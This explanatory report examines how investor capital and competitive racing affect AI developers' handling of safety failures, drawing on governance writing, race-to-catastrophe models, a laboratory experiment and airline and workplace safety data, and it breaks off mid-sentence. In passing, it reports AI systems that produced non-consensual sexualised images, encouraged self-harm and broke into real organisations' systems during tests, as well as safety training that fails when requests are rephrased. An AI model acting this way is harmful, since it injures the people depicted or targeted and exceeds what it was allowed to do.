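# How investor funding and competition affect the way AI developers respond to safety failures

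## What investor money and competition could do to a developer's response

Developers, the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models and products, regularly learn that something they have released or are about to release is unsafe. A chatbot may encourage a distressed user to self-harm, or an image generator may alter photographs of real people to make them appear naked. Sometimes a test reveals the problem before anyone is harmed. When a developer learns of a safety failure, meaning harmful or dangerous behaviour by its product, it has to decide whether to fix the product, restrict it, withdraw it, deny the problem or do nothing. Most of these responses cost money, take time or drive away users. Most leading developers also depend on outside capital and compete with a few close rivals. People who study or run these companies disagree about whether this funding and competition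 make developers slower or quicker to correct a failure.

### Two views of capital

One view is that plentiful capital and close competition give developers little reason to fix safety failures quickly. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, called an unrestrained race among a few companies for market share and investors' money "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". Hinchliffe (2026), in *Investors are pouring money into Elon Musk’s xAI*, noted that in one week in January 2026, xAI announced a $20 billion funding round while its chatbot Grok was producing sexualised images of people without their consent.

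*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes how investors could push a developer to put profit first. It starts from a 2017 argument by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about public companies. Each small shareholder has too few votes to feel responsible for the outcome of a takeover, so even shareholders who would prefer a "clean" company sell to a bidder who promises higher profits from a "dirty" one. Boards that want to stay in control adopt the dirty strategy before a bidder can. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, tried to escape this pressure by giving their boards unusual freedom from shareholders. The chapter argues that the pressure then came from "superstakeholders", the suppliers and employees who hold large stakes in the company's future profits. Its main example is from November 2023, when OpenAI's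 nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft and the staff got him reinstated. The episode is good evidence about who held power at OpenAI but weaker evidence about safety failures, because the dispute was over who should run the company, not how to repair a product.

The opposing view is that capital pays for safety work and brings in investors, insurers, courts and regulators who watch how the developer behaves. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes the aim of Anthropic, which Amodei runs, as a "race to the top": build carefully, succeed commercially, and so make safety something on which companies compete. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, give a reason why this might work. A hospital or bank can use an AI system in a real decision only as fast as it can defend that decision to a patient or a regulator, so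 the developer whose product is easiest to defend should sell first. They attach a condition, though. If buyers, insurers and owners do not ask who checked the system, the developer that pays for good governance gets nothing in return. (Three of the four work on tools for reviewing decisions, as they disclose, and so have a stake in customers asking.)

The two camps agree on more than their slogans suggest. Amodei accepts that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom, and now argues that investment in risk prevention is insufficient unless the industry also slows down. Karpf agrees about the race, adds that Anthropic is currently winning it, and doubts that the industry should police itself. Although Rosenbacke and colleagues place hope in customers, they write that capital "more often prices the speed" than the risk. The camps disagree about whether these companies' customers,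 insurers and owners push back hard enough to matter.

### Measuring a response

Responsiveness is how fast and how fully a developer acts on a known failure, and whether the action works. It has four measurable parts:

- time to acknowledge: the days between the developer learning of the failure and admitting that it exists;
- time to act: the days between the developer learning of the failure and first changing the product or access to it;
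- scope: the share of the affected users, products, countries and languages that the change covers;
- recurrence: whether the same failure appears again when people try to reproduce it after the change.

The starting date is the hardest number to obtain. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by over 100 experts, notes that developers know which safety problems arose during development, while outsiders often do not. Counting from the first news story will therefore make any company that knew earlier and kept quiet appear to have responded faster than it did.

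Recurrence deserves as much weight as speed because repairs to AI models are often incomplete. According to research that Bengio and colleagues cite, safety training can fail when a user puts a harmful request into the past tense or writes in a language that was rare in the training data. A developer could block the exact wording in a newspaper report within a day and score well on time to act, while the same failure remained for anyone who rephrased the request.

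A developer can deny the failure, stay silent, admit it without changing anything, partly restrict the product (for instance, by limiting a feature to adults or paying users), repair it, or withdraw it. These responses are ordered by how much the developer gives up, but giving up more is not always better. A denial is right when the complaint is false, and withdrawing a widely used product over a small fault may hurt more people than the fault did.

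### Kinds of capital and what each can demand

Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Bengio and colleagues estimate that this cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, a rate that would take the largest training runs past $1 billion by 2027. Few young companies could pay that much out of sales, so most need outside funders, who have different powers over the companies they fund.

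Venture investors buy shares in a private company in successive rounds. They can negotiate for a board seat, regular financial accounts or a veto over certain decisions. After they invest, their main leverage is to refuse to join the next round. They mainly want growth. In February 2026, Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. In *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes Amodei on the "incredible" pressure to survive economically while maintaining both the company's values and revenue growth that had been tenfold a year.

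Strategic investors, such as chip makers and cloud companies, also do business with the developer. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report by the US Federal Trade Commission, describes three such deals, using internal documents that the agency obtained through its legal powers. It lists publicly reported investments of $13.75 billion by Microsoft in OpenAI, and of $8 billion by Amazon and $2.55 billion by Google in Anthropic. In return, the cloud companies received equity, shares of revenue and, in some cases, the right to be consulted and to get advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer's seat on OpenAI's board until 2024. The developers promised to spend billions of the money on their investors' cloud services. At least one contract in effect barred the developer from releasing a new model itself until it had launched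 on the partner's cloud.

Such terms give a strategic investor a direct interest in release dates, and an investor that resells a model loses sales when the developer withdraws it. But that investor also has its own customers to protect from a dangerous model. The FTC staff found that investors' rights varied between deals, as did how much investors had used them. The contracts therefore give investors a way to influence a developer's response to a safety failure, but they do not show whether investors would make that response more or less cautious.

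A rich parent company has the most complete control, because it sets the budget, appoints the managers and decides where a model appears. Alphabet, which owns Google and its AI laboratory, could put its Gemini model in the summaries at the top of Google's search results and sell advertisements beside them without persuading outside investors. It can also order a product off the market or fund a long delay with money from its other businesses.

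Public shareholders can vote, file proposals, sue over misleading statements and sell their shares. SOC Investment Group's *Artificial Intelligence* describes the group's proposals at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, which ask each company to report how much revenue its AI products generate and how much they need to generate for a competitive return. The proposals seek information about profit rather than harm. Rosenbacke and colleagues want large funds to go further by asking every developer to say who has the authority to stop a release, publishing the names of developers that do not answer, and voting accordingly. Votes have limited effect where founders keep control, as they do at Anthropic after its record share offering of November 2026.

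An investor's formal rights may also be a poor guide to its real power. *Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs is strategically important*, an essay from a research training programme, points out that investors regularly fail to stop companies from ruining themselves, and that their influence probably varies by company, decision and timescale. One reader replied that Microsoft had no formal control over OpenAI in 2023 but could credibly offer to hire its staff, and that OpenAI also had to think about future investors. An investor may therefore influence a decision without any contract or vote showing it.

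### How money could weaken the pressure

Penalties and lost users do less harm to a developer with large cash reserves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that Anthropic held $131 billion in October 2026. A $1 billion fine would have taken less than one per cent of this sum. A company with that much money can also lose users for months without having to cut staff or borrow, while the same loss might close a small rival.

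Delay is expensive for a company whose valuation depends on growth. At the time of its February round, Anthropic had annualised revenue of $14 billion, and investors valued the company at about 27 times that figure. If investors kept that ratio, a safety measure that reduced yearly revenue by $1 billion would lower the company's value by about $27 billion. But a scandal that drove away the same amount of business would lower it just as much. Pressure to grow therefore weakens the case for a fix mainly when customers do not notice the failure, or when it harms people other than customers.

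Bengio and colleagues' account of market failures centres on harm to people outside the transaction, which economists call an externality. When an AI system helps a user make intimate images of a person without consent, the victim suffers the psychological and social harm, and the price of the product does not reflect it. Companies have even less reason to invest in prevention when harm is spread across many people, arrives late or is hard to trace. Courts could make the developer pay for the harm, but Bengio and colleagues are unsure whether existing liability law will lead to that. Victims may struggle to link an injury to a particular design choice, partly because companies do not publish full information about how they manage risk. Responsibility is also divided among the developer, the firm that built an application on the model, the business that deployed it and the user.

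Competitive pressure is the expected loss of users, revenue, staff or funding to rivals if a developer slows down. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a company that delays a release for more testing and loses market share to a less cautious one. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though there is limited evidence so far of their long-term effect. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that each company has a reason to spend too little on safety research and wait for its rivals' results, because the costs come early and much of the benefit goes to others.

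### How money could strengthen it

Investors' money most obviously helps by paying for people and tests. A developer short of cash or credit may know about a fault but lack the engineers to repair it or the revenue to survive a month without the product. Investment removes these obstacles, but the company still decides how to divide its budget between repairs and new models.

A wealthy developer also has more to lose. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it causes, and such a company has little reason to fear a lawsuit. Having money makes a fixed fine easier to absorb, but it also makes a developer worth suing for damages that a poorer company could never pay. Which effect is stronger depends on whether courts and regulators scale penalties to the harm. An insurer that would have to pay those damages has its own reason to inspect the developer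 and charge more for bad practices.

Customers may add to the pressure. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models businesses that pay more for safer AI because failures cost them money. In the model, competition among those businesses generally raises the developer's spending on safety. This incentive applies to harms that cost the customer money, but the victim of a faked intimate image is usually not a customer.

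Finally, raising money from the public brings duties to disclose. A company that sells shares in the United States must publish a prospectus, a legal document that tells buyers about the business and its risks. According to a count cited in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026), 69,800 of the 240,000 words in Anthropic's prospectus are about risks. Chakravorti objects that the prospectus presents harms as risks to Anthropic rather than to everyone else. Disclosure of this kind helps most where a failure threatens the share price. The prospectus also includes a warning that the company's public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation", which suggests that legal exposure can discourage candour as well as compel it.

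### The problem of uneven attention

Records of past failures can mislead anyone who uses them to test these arguments. Well-funded developers have more users and more journalists watching them, so more of their failures are recorded even if their products are no more dangerous.

Suppose two chatbots each fail once a month for every million users. One has 500 million users and the other has 5 million, so they produce 500 and 5 failures a month. Suppose also that reporters and researchers record one failure in ten at the famous company and one in fifty at the obscure one. They would then record 50 failures a month for the first chatbot and one every ten months for the second, a ratio of 500 to 1, even though the two are equally safe. Dividing by the number of users removes a factor of 100 but leaves a factor of five, which comes entirely from the difference in attention.

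Investor money also pays for developers to look for safety failures. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, later four, of its models breaking into real organisations' systems. A developer that never looked would have had no such cases to report, so its record would have looked cleaner.

Attention also distorts response times, and may make rich companies look better. A reporter's call can itself prompt a fix, so a famous developer may look quick because of press attention. The same fault at a little-known developer may go unrecorded, leaving no response time to measure. Bengio and colleagues say the lack of incident reporting and monitoring is one reason it is hard to judge how well current safety practices work.

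A fair comparison would test every developer's product for the same failure in the same way. Testers would give each product identical prompts or tasks in the same week, send each company its results on the same day, and repeat the test after a fixed interval with both the original wording and new variants. Every company would then have the same starting date, and the researcher could measure a failure rate per attempt that doesn't depend on the number of users or news stories. The researcher could then check whether investor funding or close rivals are associated with slower or less complete repairs.

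Investors choose whom to fund, so a company that attracts billions may already have been unusually careless or careful. It would help to compare how each developer responds to safety failures before and after a funding round, and to compare that change with the change at similar companies that raised no money in the same months.

Surveys that ask all developers the same questions solve part of the problem, since small and large companies get the same form. Max Tegmark, whose institute runs one, pointed out in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that more than half the companies had taken part in the latest round, after almost no interest at the beginning. But the companies write their own answers, and those that decline may differ from those that reply. The small number of developers also limits any study design. Bengio and colleagues count 12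 companies that published or updated a safety framework for their most advanced models in 2025, and a comparison among so few can detect only large differences.

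## Economic models and laboratory experiments on racing

Economists usually study legal liability, competition and investor pressure in separate models, because a model that included everything would be too complicated to solve. A developer with a faulty product faces all three at once, and a small example shows how they can change its decision.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer discovers a defect in its chatbot that will do $100 million of harm if nobody repairs it. Through lawsuits and lost customers, the developer would bear 40 per cent of that harm, or $40 million. The repair costs $30 million. In this invented example, the developer knows all these figures for certain.

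A developer with $1 billion makes the repair, because the $30 million cost is less than the $40 million of harm it would bear itself. The other $60 million of harm is an externality, so the developer ignores it. If the repair had cost $50 million, the developer would have left the defect in place, even though repairing it would have saved society as a whole $50 million.

A developer with only $10 million does not make the $30 million repair, because it cannot lose more than it owns. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. A loan would not change the decision, because the owners would be taking on $30 million of debt to protect $10 million.

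Now suppose the repair also delays the next release, which costs the rich developer $25 million in users and contracts lost to rivals. The repair now costs it $55 million in all, which is more than $40 million, so the race leads the rich developer to leave the defect in place too. Rivals gain much of the $25 million, so the cost to society rises by far less than the cost to the developer.

Finally, if investors would cut their valuation of the company by a further $20 million for doing nothing, inaction would cost $60 million and the repair $55 million, so the developer would make the repair after all. This investor discipline works here only because the $20 million is added to the $40 million that investors already expect the company to lose. Lowering the valuation by that $40 million alone would add no penalty. Investors could also lower their valuation because of the delay a repair causes,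 which would discourage the repair.

The rich developer's decision changed twice even though the harm stayed at $100 million, and the last margin was only $5 million. The outcome therefore depends on the size of each force. Theory alone cannot determine those sizes, but researchers have tried to measure them in other industries.

### Companies with too little to lose

Economists began to model the judgment-proof problem formally in the 1980s. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analysed a party that can spend x on care to lower the probability p(x) of an accident that would do harm L. Society does best when the party chooses the x that minimises x + p(x)L. But a party whose assets y are smaller than L can pay at most y, so if it is indifferent to risk, it minimises x + p(x)y instead. Shavell's example is a person with $30,000, who treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one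 of $30,000.

Suppose that $1 million of testing would cut the chance of a $100 million accident from 10 per cent to 5 per cent. The testing prevents $5 million of expected harm, so it is worth doing. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, but a company with less than $100 million can lose only what it has. Testing therefore saves it, on average, only 5 per cent of its assets, and it will test only if it has more than $20 million. Shavell proved more generally that parties with very few assets take no care, and that above that level care rises with assets.

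The legal rule also matters. Under a negligence rule, a company that has taken proper care owes nothing even if an accident happens. Testing then removes the company's entire expected liability, 10 per cent of y, so a company with just over $10 million already has reason to test.

This is the clearest theoretical reason to expect well-funded developers to be more careful. In the model, each extra dollar strengthens the incentive to take care until the company could pay for all the harm it might do, after which more money has no effect. The argument covers only harm that courts would make the developer pay for, and it fails for the largest harms. Shavell pointed out that liability for a drug with bad side effects could exhaust even a large company's assets. Anthropic's $131 billion would cover almost any lawsuit over a faulty chatbot, but not the catastrophes in the race models below.

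Insurance does not automatically solve the problem. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover for a $100,000 loss, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that person would never have borne, so many such people sensibly go without. A government can make insurance compulsory. In Shavell's model, compulsory insurance produces the right level of care if insurers can observe how careful the customer is and set the premium to match, but a fully insured customer takes no care if insurers cannot observe it. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility worth $200 million that has to buy a $1 billion policy for a nuclear plant, and might then skip extra inspections that would not affect its premium. An AI insurer would have the same difficulty if it could not tell how thoroughly a developer tests its models.

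Governments can also require a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, noted that asset and insurance requirements may both shut out some parties that should be allowed to operate. Another remedy in the 1986 paper is to extend liability to others who have assets and can control what the company does. A parent company fits that description well, but a cloud company with a large stake in a developer fits only if it can influence the developer's decisions.

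### The original race model

The companies in Shavell's model have no competitors. Much of the later work on AI races starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

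A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and every team gets 0 in a disaster. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e measures how much it minds losing. Armstrong and his co-authors call e "enmity", but for a company it could equally stand for competitive pressure.

Suppose no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more than losing, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε, at an expected cost of ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

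s = µ/(en),

or at complete safety if µ is at least en.

When µ and e both equal 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the chance rises to 80 per cent. If two teams mind losing only half as much, so that e is 0.5, both choose complete safety.

The model does not include funding, but funding could affect µ, the spread of capabilities between teams. When the spread is wide, teams have less reason to cut corners on safety, because doing so would rarely let them overtake a rival. Investors who fund several developers to about the same level would narrow the spread and make the race more dangerous. An investor who gave one developer a lead too large to overtake would widen the spread and make the race less dangerous.

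The model's most surprising result is that telling everyone how capable each team is can make disaster more likely. With two teams and µ and e at 1, the chance rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a leader who sees a rival close behind gives up precautions to stay in front. More teams also mean more danger in most versions of the model. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because the winner is then more likely to be a highly capable team that had no need to skip precautions.

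Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn added market structure to this kind of one-off game in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026). According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), they found that splitting an industry among more companies moves a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

### Splitting the incentive to race into parts

Gan's own model tries to measure why developers would race. Each of N labs decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. More research brings forward the date at which the lab's AI surpasses human scientists, and in Gan's main calculations it also raises the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy every lab's future profits. A lab that arrives earlier has better odds of winning a commercial prize, though being first does not guarantee it. Each lab's payoff is

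(chance of no catastrophe) × (discount for time taken) × (prize × chance of winning it + value the lab keeps in any case).

A lab weighs what it would lose by taking one more month against the danger the month would remove. It accepts the month only if slowing all the labs in the same way would lower the total danger, which Gan measures as cumulative hazard, by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. Under a rule that bound every lab equally, a month's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the danger by at least r. A lab acting alone needs a larger reduction because its own delay removes only one Nth of the danger and gives its rivals part of its chance at the prize.

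Gan quantifies this for three labs. Impatience (r) contributes 0.25 percentage points a month, the danger that each lab's speed creates for the others (the externality) adds 0.50, and the contest for the prize adds 7.5. The total is about 8.3 per cent a month, 33 times what a common rule would require. Racing labs get through the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If speed no longer helped a lab win the prize, they would take 55 months and the chance would be 12 per cent. Under the common rule, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 6 per cent.

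These results depend heavily on Gan's assumptions. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, then chose the value of κ to produce that share. As Gan acknowledges, the 7.5 points are therefore the remainder that the other two causes don't explain. No one has observed them in the market.

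The contest's share of the extra catastrophe risk also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule, but removing it after the externality closes only 39 per cent. The average is 65 per cent. If the chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race is 25 per cent instead of 75, the average falls to 44 per cent, and the externality becomes the larger cause. If that chance is below about 12 per cent, no value of κ produces the assumed speed.

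The formula still helps in thinking about investors, who could influence both r and π. If they demanded a return of 12 per cent a year instead of the 3 per cent Gan assumes, the hurdle would rise from about 8.3 to 10.5 per cent a month. The size of the prize matters more. When Gan halves π and keeps κ the same, labs cut research from 50 to 8 per cent of their computing power and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 per cent. On these assumptions, a valuation that depends on one company winning the market is more dangerous than investors generally wanting quick returns.

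Two other calculations bear on how much a single developer can achieve:

- If one lab slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals also slow down, from 50 to 35 per cent research. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the improvement the common rule would bring.
- If every lab raises its safety spending from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, the labs respond by racing harder. The chance of catastrophe falls to 54 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for the same spending under a common rule.

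Adding labs raises the risk of catastrophe in Gan's model. In the main version, the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two racing labs, 75 per cent with three, and 81 per cent with four. In that version, the industry's total danger at any given speed does not depend on the number of labs. If each new lab instead adds its own danger, individual labs may slow down as others enter, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated.

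### When restraint can last

Gan's labs choose one speed and keep to it, but the two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) watch each other and can speed up or pause at any time. Each firm's top speed is 1, and safety knowledge advances at a constant rate g. A disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, and it would end both firms' profits. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profit rises at rate α with its own technology and falls at rate β with its rival's.

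Let λ be the rate at which disasters strike once the leader is past the safety threshold. If that rate is constant, there are three possibilities:

- When λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), firms that start level cannot sustain restraint, and both race.
- When λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and restraint are equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone.
- When λ is above (1 − g)α, restraint is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

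With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Between them, both firms would prefer restraint, but neither can bring it about just by slowing down. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows while its rival keeps racing ends up about 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had raced from the start, a small loss but enough to keep the race going.

The formula for the lower boundary implies, unexpectedly, that fiercer rivalry (a higher β) makes restraint possible at lower levels of danger. If β rises from 1 to 1.5, the boundary falls from 0.5 to 0.25, because firms that advance together take more of each other's profits and gain less from the race.

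Restraint of this kind depends on each firm seeing what the other does. Fudenberg and Koh also consider AI models that a firm has built but not yet released. The longer a firm can hide such a model, the larger the lead it can build before its rival reacts. In the middle range, restraint fails once this delay passes a certain length. Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), assumes that a firm that stops can never restart. If rivals take too long to notice that a firm has stopped, the race can sustain itself until disaster. But faster detection is not always better when firms only partly trust each other, because each may wait for proof that the other has stopped.

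Armstrong and his co-authors found that information made a race more dangerous, whereas in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* it usually helps. Each team in Armstrong's model makes a single choice, so learning that a rival is close can only prompt a team to cut corners. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm can respond to a rival's restraint with restraint of its own. Competitor clauses in safety frameworks, which let a developer relax its rules if rivals do, are a real-world form of this conditional behaviour.

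### When customers pay for safety

The race models assume that safety slows a company down and that no customer pays for it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, by Nikita Tsoy, instead considers customers who have a financial reason to want safety. In this model, one developer supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that might use it to answer travellers' questions. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty, so accidents are part of its costs.

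The developer first decides how much to spend on safety training. It then negotiates a fee with each business. The businesses add safety training of their own and compete for customers. A business's cost per unit is

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β,

where k is the amount of safety data the business collects and n is the amount the developer collects. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the developer's general data are less useful to a travel agency than its own. The number a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the size of the penalty for imperfect training, and β is how quickly more data reduce accidents. (This β has nothing to do with the one in the previous model.)

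A business that lowers its accident costs can charge less and win customers from its competitors. The industry as a whole gains nothing when customers switch, so competing businesses spend more on safety than they would if they acted together to maximise their joint profit. Tsoy's formulas give a rough estimate of the difference. With three businesses, β at 1, and products that score 0.5 for similarity on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), each business aims for about 29 per cent more safety data than would maximise their joint profit.

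The developer has the opposite problem. Its safety training helps every business that uses the model, but it has to bargain for its share of the benefit. If businesses pay by subscription and the two sides have equal bargaining power, the developer receives half. With ρ at 0.5, it then collects only about a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. As long as the businesses still do some training, they make up the shortfall, but at a higher cost than the developer would have paid.

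Even here, more competition can reduce total safety investment, because it lowers each business's profits and sales, and so the value of preventing accidents. But more customers give the developer a reason to do more on safety, because each improvement serves more businesses.

Tsoy's result offers limited support for the idea that competition among AI developers makes them careful, because the main model has only one developer, whose customers compete with each other. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that businesses know what accidents cost them. The model best describes frequent, visible errors in products that companies buy.

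### Why the models disagree about competition

| Model | What firms compete for | Who bears the harm | Effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Being first | Every team | Usually less safety |
| Gan | A prize that favours early arrival | Every lab | Faster race and more total risk in the cases calculated |
| Fudenberg and Koh | A lead in capability | Both firms | Racing, restraint or either, depending on the danger |
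| *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* | Customers for products built on one AI model | Businesses that use the model | More safety spending by those businesses than maximises joint profit, though the total can fall |

In both Gan's and Tsoy's models, companies try to take business from each other. The results look contradictory because a company loses business by being late in Gan's model and by having accidents in Tsoy's. Competition therefore encourages a developer to fix a failure if its customers would be more likely to leave over the failure than over the delay.

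A business customer whose chatbot gives wrong answers can see the problem and switch suppliers. The victim of a faked intimate image usually isn't a customer and has no business to take elsewhere, while the users who made the images may even prefer that the product not be fixed. Competition for those users would give the developer less reason to fix it.

In the race models, a disaster ruins the companies too, which is why they sometimes hold back. Most of the failures in this report are far smaller, and a developer can easily survive them, so it lacks the fear of shared ruin that sustains restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model. It may still face lawsuits and lost sales, as in the worked example.

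None of these models of competition includes a funding round or describes a company deciding how to respond to a fault it discovers after release. They apply to that decision indirectly, when a repair would take engineers or computing power away from the next release.

### A laboratory race

Models assume that people respond to incentives in a particular way, and experiments can test whether they do. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Their main analysis covers 338 of these people, who made 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards.

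Each participant played a company in a technology race against one other person. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit of experimental money, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

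A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The maximum was the only rule that differed between the three groups.

From the second round onwards, players chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time both at 60 per cent and at 90 per cent. Before collecting data, the researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 per cent. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, was −0.03, which is practically zero. Players' willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict their choices either.

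Players in the 10 per cent risk group chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. The differences from the other groups were small to moderate (Cohen's d of 0.34 against the 60 per cent group and 0.32 against the 90 per cent group). But the researchers added this group after seeing how the first participants behaved. About 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group and 43 per cent in the 90 per cent group. Once the researchers controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the differences were no longer statistically significant.

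The pay-off rules may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. If both players choose Safe for nine rounds, the average length of a game, each earns 9 units and half the prize, or 59 in total. A player who switches to Unsafe once wins the whole prize. Even in the 90 per cent group, that single switch brings only a 10 per cent chance of a setback, so the player's expected total is about 99 units. Players facing the highest risk therefore had a good reason to be unsafe occasionally, and the experiment did not really test whether people will race when each unsafe step is very dangerous.

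Players responded more clearly to each other. In one regression, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so, which would raise a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 70 per cent. The effect was weaker in the analysis the researchers had registered in advance, which accounted for some pairs being generally less safe than others. For a player who had just chosen Safe, the rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds by about 1.3 in that analysis, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and by 1.9 in the comparable main analysis. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs. But copying could also have caused some of those differences, because a pair whose members provoked each other early on would end up less safe than others.

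The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players chose Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round were about a quarter lower for each step further ahead they were. This result was only just statistically significant, and it lost significance when Fernández Domingos and Han left each player's first move out of the regression. After both chose Unsafe, they estimated that the leader was slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. They looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against interpreting them as cause and effect.

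Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much competition itself increased unsafe choices. Measuring that effect would require a comparison group that developed the technology alone or earned no prize for finishing ahead.

The small stakes limit how far the results apply to companies. Participants received a fixed £2 and a bonus of up to £5, and no one outside the game could be hurt. A developer's managers answer to lawyers, boards and investors, have months to decide, and may care about the people their product could harm. They also stand to gain or lose far more money, which could make them either more cautious or more ruthless. The size of the effects is therefore a poor guide to how a real developer would behave. The experiment provides better evidence that people with no particular taste for risk may still abandon precautions when they see a rival do so.

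A closer test of how companies handle failures would give players a fault to repair in the middle of the race. Researchers could vary how much money each player starts with, whether a bystander pays for the damage, and whether an investor can withdraw funds after seeing what the player does.

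## Evidence from airlines, hospitals and other industries

Airlines, hospitals and mines offer evidence that the AI industry cannot yet provide, because they have many firms, long accident records and past episodes in which funding changed suddenly for reasons unrelated to safety. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) describe an ideal experiment that would give extra money at random to one of two identical companies and then count the injuries at both. Nobody can run that experiment, but a change in tax law or a banking crisis sometimes comes close.

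Studies of these industries measure three different conditions: a shortage of cash, owners who want quick returns, and fear of losing customers to competitors. Evidence about one condition is a poor guide to the others, because a leading AI developer can have plenty of cash while its investors and rivals put it under heavy pressure.

### Shortage of cash

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the accident records of 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their operating margins (the share of revenue left after operating costs) in the previous year. After allowing for differences such as flight length and foreign routes, Rose found that an operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4 per cent fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that is about one fewer accident in every four million departures. The range of uncertainty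 around this estimate just included zero, but the link became stronger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with its own record in other years. Good managers who produce both profits and safety are therefore unlikely to be the sole explanation for the result.

The link was strongest at small airlines. When Rose compared each airline with itself over time, each extra percentage point of profit margin was associated with 2.8 per cent fewer accidents at small airlines and 1.8 per cent fewer at medium-sized ones. At the six largest, the figure was 0.7 per cent, too small to distinguish from zero. Accidents are so rare that these differences between groups could be due to chance. Rose therefore also looked at incidents, which are hazardous events that cause no serious injury or damage. Higher profits were associated with fewer reported incidents at small and medium-sized airlines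 but more at the largest. Airlines report many incidents themselves, so the result for the largest airlines may reflect more careful reporting rather than less safe flying.

Cohn and Wardlaw used injury records from 25,380 US workplaces between 2002 and 2009. An increase in debt equal to 22 per cent of a company's assets went with 5.6 per cent more injuries the following year, or roughly one more for every 430 workers. Companies choose how much to borrow, however, so Cohn and Wardlaw also studied three events that changed companies' cash for unrelated reasons:

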